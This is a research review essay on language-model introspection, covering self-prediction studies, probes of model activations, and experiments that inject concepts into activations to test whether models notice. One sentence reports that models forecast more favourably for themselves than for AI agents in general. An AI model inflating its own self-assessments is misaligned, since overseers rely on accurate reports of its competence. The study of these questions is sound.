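Binder and others (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first, using the same data. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. Song and others (2025) found no such advantage when they tested models' knowledge of language. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the objection that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel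 (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that Binder's model could have succeeded by simulating its own answer. Such a simulation would be privileged access, but the model would not be observing its own workings.

Later experiments have not settled the matter. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different method and found an advantage for self-explanation. It gave separate models an explanation of an answer, written either by the model that had answered or by a different model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations were more helpful for predicting the first model's behaviour. Some of that benefit could come from access to a chain of thought,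 but the effect also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant experiment on competence in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, the other model's activations mostly predicted this equally well. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so evidence that one would succeed was usually evidence that the other would too.

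When only one of the two models was right, a model's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions but none in mathematics. In a version of the test that included a 32-billion-parameter model, the gain in AUROC, averaged over layers, never exceeded 0.034. The difference between the domains makes sense if the private information is about whether a particular model can recall a particular fact, while the difficulty of a calculation is apparent from the problem itself.

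Choosing questions on which the models disagree also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any sign of the other model's success now favors the wrong prediction. The result is therefore good evidence that some private information exists, but a poor guide to how useful that information would be in practice. The result also concerns what a probe can extract, which may be more than the model can report.

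### Can a model detect changes to its own activations?

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in 2025. He added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). So the ability was real in some sense but unreliable.

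Other researchers have repeated the result in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of the conversation, and asked about them later. The probabilities of the model's replies showed signs of the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning raised detection to up to 95.5%, with no false alarms and 71.2% of new concepts named correctly.

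What such a model detects is less clear. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added a condition where only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection there too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. They couldn't run this test on the Claude models Lindsey used. In another replication from 2026, Lederman and Mahowald found that models could notice an anomaly and still make up which concept had caused it.

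Even a model that reliably detected injected concepts would not necessarily know the limits of its competence. It could confidently recall the wrong birthplace for a famous person without anything unusual happening inside it, so an anomaly detector could miss the same errors that familiarity signals already miss.

### Introspection or a good record?

The case for introspection is strongest for a single new question. A record may show that a model gets 70% of questions about minor composers right, but it can't show whether the model has learned this composer's birthplace. Something inside the network might show that, and an outsider who sees only the question would miss it. Ashuach and colleagues' results on factual tasks support this. The case is also conceptual. A system that consults statistics about itself knows only what an outsider could know about it, and Singh and colleagues reserve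 introspection in the strong sense for systems that represent their own internal states as such.

However, a forecast is useful if it is accurate, whatever its source. Singh and colleagues describe a philosophical view that people also know their own minds through the same kind of inference they apply to others. So far, practical results favour outside evidence. A few graded trials were better predictors than the two Qwen3 models' confidence, Claude Sonnet 4 interpreted other models' records better than those models did, and other models' results predicted accuracy by subject better than any self-report. Using an outside predictor also avoids a model's bias towards itself. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models made more favourable forecasts for themselves than for AI agents in general.

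Introspection therefore isn't necessary for self-knowledge defined by prediction and action, and a record is the better starting point for whole tasks. For individual facts, introspection may still add information that no record contains. Combining the two doesn't necessarily improve predictions. When Blandfort and Pawar trained a predictor on both other models' results and a model's forecasts about itself, the predictor did about as well as the better of the two sources on each evaluation.

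A fairer test would give the model and an outside predictor the same question and the model's full record, and let the model also use any information it has about its own state. Both would forecast the model's success on new questions that comparable models answer differently. If the model's forecasts were better by a useful margin, introspection would be worth training for. Otherwise, developers could get the same benefit by keeping better records.
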